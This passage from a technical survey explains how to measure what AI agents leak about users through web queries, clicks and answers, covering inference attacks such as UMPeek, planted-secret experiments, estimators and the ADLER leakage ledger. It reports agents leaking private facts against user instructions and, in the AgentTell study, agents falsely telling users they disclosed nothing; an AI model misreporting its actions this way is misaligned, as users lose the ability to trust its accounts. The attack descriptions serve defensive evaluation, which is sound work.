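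In a small test with 13 user profiles, instructing the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%, possibly because the instruction drew the model's attention to those details. Removing the details from the prompt is much safer. A fully removed detail leaks zero bits, because the agent's behaviour can't depend on something it never received. This only works for details that the task doesn't need, and they have to be identified first. Roh and colleagues used a second language model to identify them and checked its work by hand.

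The researchers also tried ten prompts on three commercial agents. They found no irrelevant disclosures by Brave AI Browsing or ChatGPT Atlas, but Perplexity Comet pasted an entire forwarded email, including a history of childhood abuse, into the search box of a therapist directory. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* dates these tests to September 2025. The tests are weak evidence for ranking the products today, and two of the study's four authors work for Brave, which makes one of the three agents.

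### What a series of queries gives away

Counting disclosures doesn't show what an observer could infer from them. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a language model only an agent's web queries, in order, and asking it to reconstruct private facts. In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth of a grocery company's online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer in a private document, then searches for when Instagram's share of some content was 15%. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

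The 1,001 tasks combine private company documents with public web pages, mostly in chains where the answer to one question forms part of the next. A run counts as a leak if the observing model gets at least one private fact fully or partly right. The table shows the results of training a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two ways.

| Training | Tasks solved | Runs that leaked | Runs that leaked, with Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge (100 tasks) |
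|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 52.0% |
| Rewards for solving tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 75.7% |
| Rewards for solving tasks and for not leaking | 58.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% |

Training for task success alone increased leakage, partly because the agent searched more. But the number of queries is a poor guide to leakage. The agent trained for privacy made more web queries per task than the untrained agent (5.1 against 3.8), yet it leaked far less because it named the company in only 17% of its queries, compared with 43% for the untrained agent. Removing every name from the privacy-trained agent's queries before sending them reduced leakage further, to 1.1%, but also reduced the share of tasks solved to 52.6%.

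Opus found more leaks than the original observer on the same 100 tasks, although some of the difference may come from how it graded the answers. A low score against one observer therefore doesn't rule out that a better observer would find more leaks. The scores also count each recovered fact as one leak, even though a growth figure with 100 equally likely values is worth 6.6 bits and a yes-or-no fact at most 1.

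### Rebuilding a profile from what a service shows

The second leak predates AI agents. In *Private Information Disclosure from Web Searches*, Castelluccia, De Cristofaro and Perito (2010) rebuilt people's Google search histories from the suggestions that appear as a user types. Google protected the history page with a password check, but it sent personalised suggestions to anyone who presented the user's sign-in cookie, which travelled unencrypted.

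Their program used a captured cookie to request suggestions for searches beginning with each of 121 common letter pairs, such as "co". Google returned at most three past searches for each pair. If it returned three, there were probably more, so the program added a third letter and asked again. With about 440 requests per person, the program recovered on average 65% of the searches in which the volunteers had clicked a result, and with about 2,000 requests it recovered 81%. Google responded by suspending suggestions based on search history while it investigated.

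That attack needed a stolen cookie, but an assistant with memory can also leak to people it is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a supplier who exchanges messages with it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called UMPeek that sends only ordinary requests. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant suggests vegetarian places. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the choice persists, then asks the assistant to arrange catering. Vegetarian catering would support the guess that the user is vegetarian, while a steakhouse would count against it.

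In a comparison on 3,072 test cases, UMPeek reached an F1 score of 0.65 for facts about the user. A fixed list of about as many requests reached 0.28, so most of the gain came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. Li and colleagues then tested memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, with 20 stored facts each and three requests per fact. UMPeek scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.18 for the best of seven other attacks. These scores apply only to facts that the service had kept, and on Google's service the margin was within the statistical error.

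An assistant can even reveal a memory that its answer never mentions. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine answers whether a given memory, such as a health condition, had been in its context. It said yes in 63.8% of cases where the memory was present and 31.9% where it was absent. If each case is equally likely, the chance of a correct guess rises from 50% to 66%, which gives a min-entropy leakage of:

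log₂(0.66 / 0.50) = 0.40 bits per memory

The same calculation gives 0.08 bits for a language model that only looked for the memory in the text. The test covered 15 memories from one user profile, so the figure may not generalise.

Fairoze and colleagues report some leakage in bits, for random numbers that a model was told to protect. With the most revealing prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked about 4.6 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit number, apparently because it avoided writing the protected number when it listed others. Open-ended prompts revealed almost nothing.

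No published study appears to report how many bits an agent's personalised search results reveal. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, found no benchmark that tests an agent on all its data sources under one privacy policy.

### Measuring with twin accounts

The basic method comes from *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017). They created search accounts that differed in one feature, ran the same queries from each, and compared the differences in results with the variation that occurs without personalisation. That variation arises when the engine updates its index, its data centres are out of sync, or it is testing a new ranking on some users. Among 300 recruited users, 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed because of personalisation. In the controlled tests, only being signed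 in and the user's location had a measurable effect. Those measurements are old, but the design still works and can be extended to agents.

1. Create three accounts. Account A has a search history that points to MS. Accounts B and C have identical histories that point to migraine. All three histories are equally long and equally recent.
2. Give the agent the same task in all three accounts at the same moment, from the same network and with the same browser settings. Keep the diagnosis out of the agent's own context.
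3. Leave a gap between tasks. Hannák and colleagues searched for "hawaii" and then for a clothing chain from Boston, and Google listed the chain's shops in Hawaii as well.
4. Turn each page of results into an observation by a rule written down beforehand, such as whether an MS centre is among the first three results.
5. Estimate one channel matrix from A and B and another from B and C. B and C have the same profile, so any leakage between them is noise.
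6. Repeat with new sets of accounts, and assign the histories to them at random. A service may keep one account in a ranking test for weeks, and no number of runs with the same three accounts can separate that from the effect of the diagnosis.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) argues that test accounts run by simple scripts behave too predictably, and proposes running them with AI agents. But two agents with the same instructions will browse differently, so accounts B and C would no longer be identical. An evaluator can build realistic histories and keep the accounts identical by recording one agent's browsing and replaying it in both.

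Suppose many runs give these invented frequencies:

| Account | MS centre in the first three results | No MS centre |
|---|---|---|
| A (MS) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B (migraine) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C (migraine, control) | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Adding the column maxima gives the min-capacity for each pair:

A and B: log₂(0.60 + 0.80) = 0.49 bits

B and C: log₂(0.24 + 0.80) = 0.06 bits

Noise alone produces an apparent leak of 0.06 bits, so most of the 0.49 bits comes from the profile, provided there are enough runs for both estimates to be reliable. If one user in 20 has MS and the rest have migraine, seeing an MS centre raises the probability of MS from 5% to 13.6%. That is a pointwise leakage of 1.4 bits, although the best guess is still migraine.

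An observer who sees only the agent's answer learns less than one who sees the search results. Suppose the agent recommends an MS centre in 70% of runs where one is among the first three results and in 10% of other runs. It recommends one in 46% of runs for account A and 22% for account B, so the min-capacity falls to log₂(0.46 + 0.78), or 0.31 bits. The answer cannot reveal more about the profile than the results do if the agent has no other information about the user.

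Most agents do have other information. To find out which leak is responsible, the evaluator can run the test twice, first changing only the stored profile and then changing only the agent's context. In the second test, the queries are the observation, and the resulting matrix measures what they reveal to the search engine. A third test that changes both is still necessary, because an agent that knows the diagnosis may pick out the results that the profile brought up.

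### Why counting gives no useful limit

Counting works well for links because a page offers only a few, but an agent that writes an eight-word query from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can send 106 bits, enough for almost any short secret. The agent's software can lower this limit, for example by making the agent pick from 64 queries written in advance. Each search then leaks at most 6 bits to the search engine, although few research tasks fit such a list.

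Restricting the agent in a similar way doesn't control the second leak, because the service chooses the results. If the service picks and orders ten results from 1,000 candidates, a page can carry up to 99.6 bits. This limit is valid but too high to rule out one page revealing everything about a secret with 1,000 values. In the invented example, the page revealed less than half a bit.

A measured matrix gives a more realistic figure, but it can go out of date quickly. The evaluator can't inspect the ranking rules, and Hannák and colleagues warn that their findings may hold only for a short time because search engines keep changing. Each test run also adds to the account's history, so the hundredth run samples a different matrix from the first. Fresh accounts avoid this problem, but real users have old accounts, and their leakage may differ.

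The problem is even harder when the observer can choose the questions. Twin accounts measure leakage only for the tasks the evaluator tried, and UMPeek more than doubled its score by choosing better tasks.

### Hiding the query and its costs

*Private information retrieval* is a family of cryptographic methods for fetching an item from a database without revealing to the server which item it was. In the basic version, the server has to process every item for every request, because skipping one would show that the user didn't want it. This is practical for a small directory but takes a great deal of computation for an index of the web. A search engine would also have to rank pages for a query that it can't read.

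For small collections, it is simpler to download everything and choose in private. Liang and colleagues propose a similar defence against their own attack, in which the agent fetches pages by a rule that ignores the private context, then selects from a local copy. This needs no extra calls to the language model, but the agent downloads pages it won't use. The defence cut the attack's F1 for user profiles from 0.80 to 0.39.

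Another approach pools the searches of many users so that the search engine can't tell who asked what. *Private Web Search with an Expected Constant Round* (2016) describes a protocol that does this without changes to the search engine. The protocol requires a channel on which members can broadcast to one another, and the paper left unfinished the problem of managing a group whose members come and go. Pooling doesn't help if the query itself identifies the user.

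Decoy queries are simpler. *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes a well-known tool that mixes automatic searches with the user's own. Even if decoys look exactly like real queries, each further bit they hide doubles the number of searches. An agent could hide which of the four neurological diagnoses a user has by always searching for all four, but hiding one diagnosis among 1,000 in the same way would take 1,000 searches.

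Choosing new decoys each time can undo the protection. Suppose an agent searches for the real diagnosis along with five decoys drawn at random from 1,000 diagnoses, then repeats the search the next day with five newly drawn decoys. The chance that at least one decoy appears on both days is about 2.5%, so the search engine can nearly always identify the real diagnosis by comparing the two lists. To prevent this, the agent has to use the same five decoys every time.

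Decoys also fill the stored profile with illnesses the user doesn't have, which makes personalised results less useful. If the aim is to stop results from revealing the profile, the agent can do this with less work by searching without an account and deleting its cookies after each task. The service can then tailor results only to what it sees during the task and to the user's approximate location, so the user loses the benefits of personalisation.

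## Estimating leakage from recorded runs

The channel matrices in the earlier examples contain invented numbers. To fill one in for a real agent, an evaluator has to record many runs. Ordinary logs of the agent at work are not enough, because an evaluator can't tell from them whether the data the agent held affected what it did. If an agent holding an MS patient's record opened the websites of two MS centres, the record may have caused those visits, or the agent may open the same two sites for everyone because a directory lists them first.

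Logs from many users aren't enough to measure how much agents leak from medical records. People with MS ask different questions from people with migraine, so their agents' traffic would differ even if the agents ignored the records.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, showed that this problem is general. They studied how an outsider can tell whether a website uses a piece of data. They proved that no outside test can establish with certainty that information flows, because some system that ignores the data could behave the same way, and that no such test can establish that none flows. But they also proved that a system violates noninterference exactly when the secret has a causal effect on what the observer sees. A randomised experiment, like a drug trial, can provide strong statistical evidence of such an effect.

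### The planted-secret experiment

In a planted-secret experiment, the evaluator gives the agent a made-up secret, varies it at random and holds everything else fixed. The steps for the clinic agent are as follows.

1. Write four medical records that have the same length and differ only in the diagnosis. Make sure that file names and web addresses don't give the diagnosis away, so that the agent can learn it only from the record.
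2. Fix the model version, the task, the network location and the browser settings, and start every run with an empty browser profile. If the websites change often, use a stored copy.
3. Draw the diagnosis for each run at random. If all the MS runs took place on one afternoon and a website was down at the time, the change in traffic would look like a leak.
4. Add some runs without a record, to see what the agent does by default.
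5. Record everything from the observer's position. For a site operator, that is the server log, and for an internet provider, the captured packets. Keep the runs in which the agent requested nothing.
6. Divide the runs into two parts before looking at them. Fit the estimator on one part and test it on the other.

The evaluator should analyse the whole observation rather than just search it for the name of the disease. Huang and colleagues found that counting only exact matches can understate what an attacker could learn from an agent's output.

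*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on browser agents, with six models and 9,760 sessions. The agent learned a fact about the user on one site, such as trade union membership, then did a different task on a second site, such as registering the user for an event. The second site offered one option for each possible value of that fact, plus a general option that completed the task equally well. The user had told the agent not to give personal details to any website. The researchers varied the fact and shuffled the options between sessions, and read the agent's choice from the second site's server log.

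Agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of sessions. When the secret had a different value, they chose that option in only 1.2% of sessions, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. In runs without a secret, they chose the general option 87.2% of the time. These rates may not carry over to real websites, because the test pages were simple and listed an option for every possible secret.

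The agents' own accounts were less reliable than the server log. In 34.5% of the sessions that leaked, the agent told the user it had disclosed no personal or account information.

Leakage also depended on whether the first task required the agent to use the secret. When it did, the matching option was 70.7 percentage points more common than in runs without a secret. When the agent could do the task using other details, the difference was 32.0 points. An evaluator should therefore plant the secret where the agent would come across it in practice.

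Rerunning failed sessions could hide a leak. Shahriar and colleagues treated a session as a failure and ran it again if the agent never reached the second site. This happened in 2.3% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5 and 19.4% with GPT-5.6 Luna. If an agent fails more often with some secrets than with others, its failures carry information about the secret, and discarding them lowers the estimate.

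### Counting frequencies

The simplest estimator counts how often each observation follows each diagnosis, treats these frequencies as the channel matrix, and applies the formula for mutual information. This *plug-in* estimate tends to be too high because it counts chance differences between the rows as leakage.

The size of the error follows from writing mutual information as H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). With *N* runs, a plug-in entropy over *c* possible outcomes is too low by about (*c* − 1)/(2*N*) nats. For *m* secrets and *k* observations, the joint entropy H(X, Y) has *mk* outcomes and the largest error. Combining the three errors and converting to bits gives:

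bias ≈ (*m* − 1)(*k* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits

For the clinic matrix, with four diagnoses, three sites and 500 runs, the bias is 0.009 bits, which is small compared with the leakage of 0.36 bits. The *Miller–Madow correction* subtracts this bias from the estimate. Metere uses corrected mutual information to measure how much of a covert channel remains after filtering, so that a small sample doesn't inflate the result.

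The correction fails when the bias is large. Suppose the evaluator compares two equally likely diagnoses over 500 runs, and the observation is the first domain that the agent contacts, out of 1,000 possible domains:

bias ≈ (1 × 999) / (2 × 500 × 0.693) = 1.44 bits

The sample is far too small. Even an agent that ignored the diagnosis and picked domains at random would produce a plug-in estimate of about 0.8 bits, when two equally likely diagnoses contain only 1 bit. This is because most of the domains in the recordings would appear only once, and each of those would seem to identify a diagnosis.

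Subtracting 1.44 bits from this estimate gives a negative number. The usual version of the correction counts only the combinations of diagnosis and domain that occur in the recordings, so it subtracts 0.07 bits and leaves about 0.7 bits of spurious leakage.

Reducing the bias to 0.05 bits would take more than 14,000 runs. Sorting the domains into ten categories before the experiment reduces the bias to 0.013 bits with the original 500 runs. However, the grouped estimate misses any leakage through the agent's choice of domain within a category.

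### Training an attacker

An evaluator can also build the attack. A classifier learns from one part of the runs to guess the diagnosis from the observation, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on the rest. If there are *m* equally likely secrets, a blind guess is right with probability 1/*m*. If the classifier is right with probability *a*, the best possible attacker is right at least as often, so:

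min-entropy leakage ≥ log₂(*a* · *m*)

With equally likely diagnoses, the best possible attacker on the clinic matrix is right 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to the min-capacity of 1.20 bits. A classifier that is right 50% of the time would show that at least 1 bit leaks. If that accuracy came from 200 test runs, the true accuracy might be as low as 44%, so the evaluator could claim with 95% confidence only that at least about 0.8 bits leak.

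The formula is wrong if some secrets are more likely than others. Under the original prior, 60% of users have migraine, so a program that always answers "migraine" is right 60% of the time. The formula would give log₂(0.60 × 4), or 1.26 bits, for this program even though it doesn't read the traffic. The evaluator has to divide the accuracy by the largest prior probability instead, which gives log₂(0.60/0.60), or zero.

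The attacker can be very simple. Shahriar and colleagues tested several secrets, including the user's occupation, which had three possible values. A site could guess the occupation that matches the page the agent opens, and guess at random if the agent opens the general page. When GPT-5.6 Luna had looked up the user's job title, it opened the matching page every time, which leaks log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. When it had looked up the expiry date of the user's professional registration, it opened the matching page 44% of the time. If it opened the general page in all other sessions, the site would be right 63% of the time, and the agent would leak 0.92 bits. But each of these results comes from only nine sessions, so the true rate behind the 44% could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

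Neural networks can also estimate lower bounds on mutual information. Kaneko and Baldwin used three such methods, with separate data for training, tuning and testing, and reported the largest of the three results. The largest of several noisy results tends to be too high, even if each is right on average. They call their choice conservative because each method gives a lower bound, but that doesn't remove the bias from picking the largest. It is safer to choose the method on the tuning data and report only its result on the test data.

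### Estimating the best possible attack

A classifier's accuracy depends on how well it suits the data. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) is a program for estimating the *Bayes risk*, which is the error of the best possible attacker. Given a new observation, it finds the most similar observation in the training runs and guesses that observation's secret. If several are equally similar, it guesses the most common secret among them. For a browsing agent, similarity could be the share of domains that two runs have in common. The program measures its error on held-out runs and converts its accuracy into min-entropy leakage, as for any other classifier.

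If the number of possible observations is finite, the error approaches the Bayes risk for any channel matrix as the number of runs grows. This is because every observation that can occur eventually appears many times in the training runs, so the majority vote picks its most likely secret. Delays and other continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly, so for these the program takes a vote among the *k* nearest observations. To keep the guarantee, *k* has to grow with the number of runs, but more slowly, for example logarithmically.

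The nearest-neighbour method saves the most data when similar observations tend to come from the same secret. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible observations, its estimate came within 5% of the true error after 333 runs, while counting frequencies took 35,016. In a system with a random channel matrix, where the similarity of observations gives no information about the secret, the two methods needed the same number of runs for a precise estimate.

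In another test, on location data with added noise, the true leakage was 1.99 bits. The older tool leakiEst, which counts frequencies, estimated 2.59 bits, while F-BLEAU estimated 1.86. Too little data often pushes the two estimates in opposite directions, because chance patterns inflate the plug-in estimate and weaken an attack on new runs. If the two methods disagree, the evaluator needs more runs.

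The guarantee doesn't include a sufficient number of runs, and no single number is enough for every system, whatever the method. Cherubin and colleagues constructed a case where their own method does badly. One secret produces only even numbers between 0 and 9,999, and the other only odd ones. Anyone who knows the rule can tell the secrets apart, so the full 1 bit leaks. But the nearest neighbours of a new number belong to the wrong secret. According to their formula, the method is still wrong 47% of the time after 10,000 runs, which gives an estimated leakage of 0.07 bits. Counting frequencies is wrong 18% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.71 bits. An agent could leak in this way by making the size of a request odd or even.

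F-BLEAU also provides no confidence intervals. Cherubin and colleagues tested it on timings from the chips in European passports, where the secret was whether the attacker had encountered the passport before. In two of the four data sets, leakiEst found no significant leakage, but F-BLEAU's attack was right 51% and 54% of the time. The researchers treat both results as working attacks, but with only about 1,000 examples, random guessing would score 51% or more about a quarter of the time, even if every example served as a test. The 54% result is much better evidence, since guessing would score that high less than 1% of the time.

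### What website fingerprinting research learned

Much of the experience with these methods comes from *website fingerprinting*, in which an observer uses the size and timing of encrypted traffic to work out which site someone is visiting. Most of this research concerns Tor, a network that hides the sites' addresses. Researchers usually judged a defence by whether the known attacks failed against it.

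Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, instead set a limit on every attack that uses a given set of traffic features, such as packet counts. The limit rests on a classical result that links the Bayes risk *R*\* to the error *R*ₙₙ of a simple nearest-neighbour rule when there is plenty of data:

*R*\* ≥ ((*m* − 1)/*m*) · [1 − √(1 − (*m*/(*m* − 1)) · *R*ₙₙ)]

The clinic matrix shows how tight the limit is. With equally likely diagnoses, an attacker who copies the diagnosis from one random earlier run with the same click is wrong 50% of the time. The formula implies that the best possible attacker is wrong at least 32% of the time, and that attacker is actually wrong 42.5% of the time. From the 50% and the 32%, an evaluator would conclude that between 0.99 and 1.44 bits leak. The true amount is 1.20 bits.

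Cherubin put an attacker's lowest possible error at 69.0% for Tamaraw, a defence that makes pages take more than four times as long to load, and at 48.6% for WTF-PAD, which adds dummy packets without delaying the real ones. A deep-learning attack later identified sites behind WTF-PAD with an error of only 10%. The attack used different recordings, so the two WTF-PAD figures are not strictly comparable, but a limit calculated for one set of features doesn't apply to an attacker who finds better ones.

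*Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (Li, Guo and Hopper, 2017) estimated the mutual information between the site visited and 3,043 traffic features, using more than 200,000 visits. Without a defence, no single feature leaked more than 3.45 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify one of 100 equally likely sites. The paper then tested defences on 94 sites, where the maximum is 6.55 bits. The table shows one setting of each defence. The third column applies the formula log₂(*a* · *m*) to the accuracy of the paper's attack.

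| Defence | Accuracy of the attack | Min-entropy leakage shown by the attack | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersequence | 53.2% | At least 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| WTF-PAD | 34.0% | At least 5.0 bits | 6.4 bits |
| Tamaraw | 9.7% | At least 3.2 bits | 3.3 bits |
| BuFLO | 7.4% | At least 2.8 bits | 4.6 bits |

Accuracy and mutual information give opposite rankings for two pairs of defenses. By accuracy, WTF-PAD looks safer than Supersequence, and BuFLO looks safer than Tamaraw. The mutual information estimate for WTF-PAD is close to the maximum, which is consistent with the later success of the deep-learning attack. *Tik-Tok* (2019) applied the same method to packet timing in undefended traffic and found up to 2.97 bits in a single feature and 6.56 bits in the per-second packet counts.

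Accuracy can be misleading because it ignores the pattern of errors. Li and colleagues show that when an attack identifies 100 sites with 5% accuracy, its guesses can carry anywhere from 0.06 to 6.36 bits of mutual information. At the upper end, the attack nearly always mistakes a given site for the same wrong one, so anyone who knows the pattern can work out the right answer. But their own estimates depend on the list of features, and they acknowledge that it may omit informative ones.

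### When no attack succeeds

An attack can prove that information leaks, but its failure doesn't set an upper limit on how much. WTF-PAD's original evaluation found an attack accuracy of at most 26%. Li and colleagues raised this to 34% with more features, before the deep-learning attack reached 90%. An upper limit has to come from a bound on what the agent can do, such as the number of links it may choose from.

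Even against a fixed attacker, sessions without leaks are weak evidence of a low leak rate unless there are many of them. Suppose an evaluator runs 48 sessions and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁴⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 6%. At 95% confidence, the agent could still leak in up to about 6% of sessions, or about three of the next 48. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 sessions without a leak, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

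This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent and resemble real use. If the evaluator runs one task 48 times and the agent behaves almost identically each time, the result provides little information about other tasks. When the confidence interval for a secret includes zero, Shahriar and colleagues report insufficient evidence of a leak, which doesn't establish that there is none.

### Signs of a bad estimate

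Several checks can reveal that an estimate of mutual information is wrong, even if the true leakage is unknown.

- *It exceeds the secret's entropy.* Four equally likely diagnoses contain 2 bits, so an estimate of 2.3 bits must be wrong.
- *It survives shuffled labels.* If the evaluator reassigns the diagnoses to the runs at random and repeats the calculation, any remaining leakage is an error. In the example with 1,000 domains, the shuffled data would still show about 0.8 bits. Tschantz and colleagues recommend comparing the real result with many shuffled ones, because this test requires little knowledge of how the system works. The shuffling has to follow the original assignment. In a test with twin accounts, for example, all runs from one account must keep the same label.
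- *It is lower than an attack has already shown.* Li and colleagues tried a standard estimator that found only about 2 bits of leakage for 100 undefended sites. Attacks were already identifying such sites with 90% accuracy, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 5.5 bits.
- *It rises when the observation becomes less detailed.* In the study by Li and colleagues, the number of outgoing packets leaked 3.26 bits, but the same number after rounding leaked 3.45. Rounding may help a particular classifier, but it can't add information, so at least one of these estimates is wrong. Their 90% confidence intervals for single features were less than 0.18 bits wide, narrower than this gap. They calculated the intervals by resampling the same recordings, which reveals random error but not bias.
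- *It keeps moving as the evaluator adds runs.* A plug-in estimate that is still falling, or an attack that is still improving, needs more data.
- *It shifts when the model or the websites change.* The evaluator can repeat a fixed set of runs at the start and end of the experiment and compare the results. Even a model with an unchanged name can vary, because some hosts run it at lower numerical precision. Shahriar and colleagues tied two of their models to specific hosts for this reason. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, the recordings mix several channels, and the estimate may not describe any of them.

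## Setting a budget and keeping account of it

A leakage figure becomes useful once the user has a limit to compare it with. The limit should come from a risk that people can judge, such as the chance that an observer guesses the secret. Converting that risk into bits is simple, but the result depends heavily on the choice of leakage measure.

### From a tolerated risk to a number

Suppose the secret is a six-digit code, all million codes are equally likely, and the user accepts that an observer with one guess may be right at most 1 time in 1,000. Without any leak, the observer would be right 1 time in a million. Min-capacity limits the factor by which this chance can rise, and here the factor is 1,000:

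min-capacity budget = log₂(0.001 / 0.000001) = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

For mutual information, the calculation compares two situations. In the real one, the observation comes from a run with the user's code, and the observer's guess is right with probability *r*. In the other, someone has swapped in an observation from an unrelated run, so the guess is right with probability 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of codes. Mutual information equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two situations. Keeping only one fact about each, whether the guess was right, cannot increase the divergence. Hence:

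mutual information ≥ *r* ln(*rm*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − 1/*m*)]

With *r* = 0.001 and *m* = 1,000,000, the right-hand side is 0.0069 − 0.0010, or about 0.006 nats (0.0085 bits). If the mutual information stays below that limit, no observer can be right more than 1 time in 1,000. A larger budget would not guarantee this, because an agent that reveals the correct code in one run out of 1,000, and a random wrong code in all the others, leaks exactly that limit.

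The same risk therefore corresponds to about 10 bits of min-capacity but less than a hundredth of a bit of mutual information. If a specification says "at most 10 bits" without naming the measure, and the evaluator checks mutual information, the formula allows the observer to be right 55% of the time. The opposite mistake, a min-capacity limit of 0.0085 bits, would let the chance of a correct guess rise only from 1 in a million to 1.006 in a million, which rules out almost any useful behaviour.

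| Secret (all values equally likely) | Tolerated chance of a correct guess | Min-capacity budget | Mutual information budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.0085 bits |
| Six-digit code | 34% | 18.4 bits | 5.8 bits |
| One of 1,000 diagnoses | 1% | 3.32 bits | 0.020 bits |
| One of four diagnoses | 30% | 0.26 bits | 0.009 bits |

Short secrets get very small budgets. A free choice between two pages can carry 1 bit, so an agent with a budget of 0.26 bits can't make even one such choice.

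If the values are not equally likely, the min-capacity budget is log₂(tolerated chance / largest prior probability). Suppose 1% of users choose 123456 as their code. An observer who always guesses 123456 is already right 1 time in 100, so no leakage budget can bring the risk down to 1 in 1,000.

A min-capacity budget limits only an average. An agent that reveals the whole code in one run out of 1,000 and nothing in the other runs stays within a 10-bit budget, so the specification also needs a limit on the leakage from any single observation.

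Shannon capacity gives lower figures than min-capacity and can understate how much a signal helps an observer who is guessing. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) explains that Shannon capacity is lower because it counts only messages that a receiver can reconstruct reliably. Reliability matters when a sender and receiver have agreed on a code, but an observer can benefit from a guess that is only more likely to be right. For example, a yes-or-no signal that is right three times out of four has a Shannon capacity of 0.19 bits, but it raises the chance of guessing an evenly balanced secret from 50% to 75%, a min-entropy leakage of 0.58 bits.

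### ADLER, a working leakage ledger

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a leakage ledger built for a language model assistant. In the system, called ADLER, a small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a larger cloud model receives only a *public view* that the user has approved, such as the question without the document. The two models write the answer together.

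Other ways of combining two models can leak text that never appears in the answer. Suppose the user asks whether they can afford a $5,000 transfer. The small model, which can see the bank statement, drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it" and sends this to the cloud model for checking. The cloud model rejects the draft and writes "It depends on your balance." The final answer omits the balance, but the cloud has already received it. Yuan and colleagues tested this design by planting six-digit codes in documents and asking for them. The code never appeared in an answer, yet the cloud received all six digits through rejected drafts in 5 of 48 sessions.

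ADLER prevents this by sending the cloud nothing except the public view and the answer so far. It builds the answer as follows.

1. The cloud streams the continuation it considers most likely, along with the probabilities of its 64 likeliest candidates for each token.
2. The user's device turns these into a *public reference*, a probability for every possible token that doesn't depend on the private document.
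3. The device raises the probability of tokens that the document supports and lowers that of the others, then draws the next token at random from the adjusted probabilities.
4. If the drawn token matches the cloud's, the process continues. If it differs, or after eight tokens, the device sends the answer so far and the cloud resumes from there.

The strength of the adjustment is a number λ between 0 and 1. If the public reference gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*), and *s*(*x*) is a score for how strongly the private document supports it, the adjusted probability is:

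μ(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · e^(λ*s*(*x*))

At λ = 0, the answer follows the public reference and reveals nothing more about the document. Before drawing each token, the ledger charges the divergence between the adjusted and reference probabilities:

charge = Σ μ(*x*) ln[μ(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

Suppose the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "It" 0.8, and the private document moves these to 0.9 and 0.1. The charge is 0.9 ln 4.5 + 0.1 ln 0.125, or 1.15 nats. If only 0.5 nats remain in the budget, the device lowers λ until the charge is 0.5, which brings the probability of "Yes" down to about 0.66. The budget is then spent, so the rest of the answer follows the public reference.

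### What the ledger guarantees

Yuan and colleagues prove in three steps that if the charges for an answer never total more than β nats, the cloud's mutual information with the private document is at most β nats.

First, by the chain rule for divergence, the divergence between ADLER's answer and one that follows the public reference equals the expected sum of the charges for each token, which is at most β. Second, the reference process is the same for every private document, so the average divergence between ADLER's answers for each document and the mixture of answers over all documents is also at most β. This average is the mutual information. Finally, the public view, the cloud's own replies and the answer determine everything the cloud receives, so the bound on the answer covers the whole exchange.

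The bound holds even if the cloud returns made-up probabilities, because the device calculates the charges. It would also hold if the small model were trying to leak the document, as long as the program that adjusts the probabilities and draws the tokens is trustworthy.

By the formula above, a budget of 4 nats keeps the chance of correctly guessing a random six-digit code below 34%. A budget of 16 nats does not limit that chance, because the code contains only 13.8 nats. Reducing the chance to 1 in 1,000 requires the budget of 0.006 nats, and Yuan and colleagues say that with so small a budget the answer can depend very little on the secret.

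The ledger can also charge by *Rényi divergence* of order α, which gives more weight to improbable but revealing answers as α increases. All the experiments used order 1, which is the ordinary divergence. For the same code and the same tolerated risk, the budget would be 0.006 nats at order 1 and 0.69 nats at order 2. It approaches 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, as the order goes to infinity, where the charge depends only on the most revealing outcome. The charge for an answer also rises with the order, so these larger budgets are not more permissive.

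### What ADLER's answers cost

The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with every number hidden from the cloud. The cloud model had 7 billion parameters and the local model 0.5 billion. The table gives both strict and lenient accuracy figures because small models often don't use the required answer format. Lenient scoring also accepts other common formats.

| Method | Accuracy, lenient | Accuracy, strict | Average charge per answer |
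|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model without the numbers | 2% | 1% | None |
| Local model alone | 41% | 11% | None |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 2% | 1% | 16 nats |
| ADLER, budget of 32 nats (single run) | 7% | 6% | 32 nats |
| ADLER, budget of 64 nats (single run) | 53% | 49% | 59 nats |
| ADLER, no limit | 83% | 77% | 72 nats |
| Whole problem uploaded to the cloud | 92% | 87% | Not applicable |

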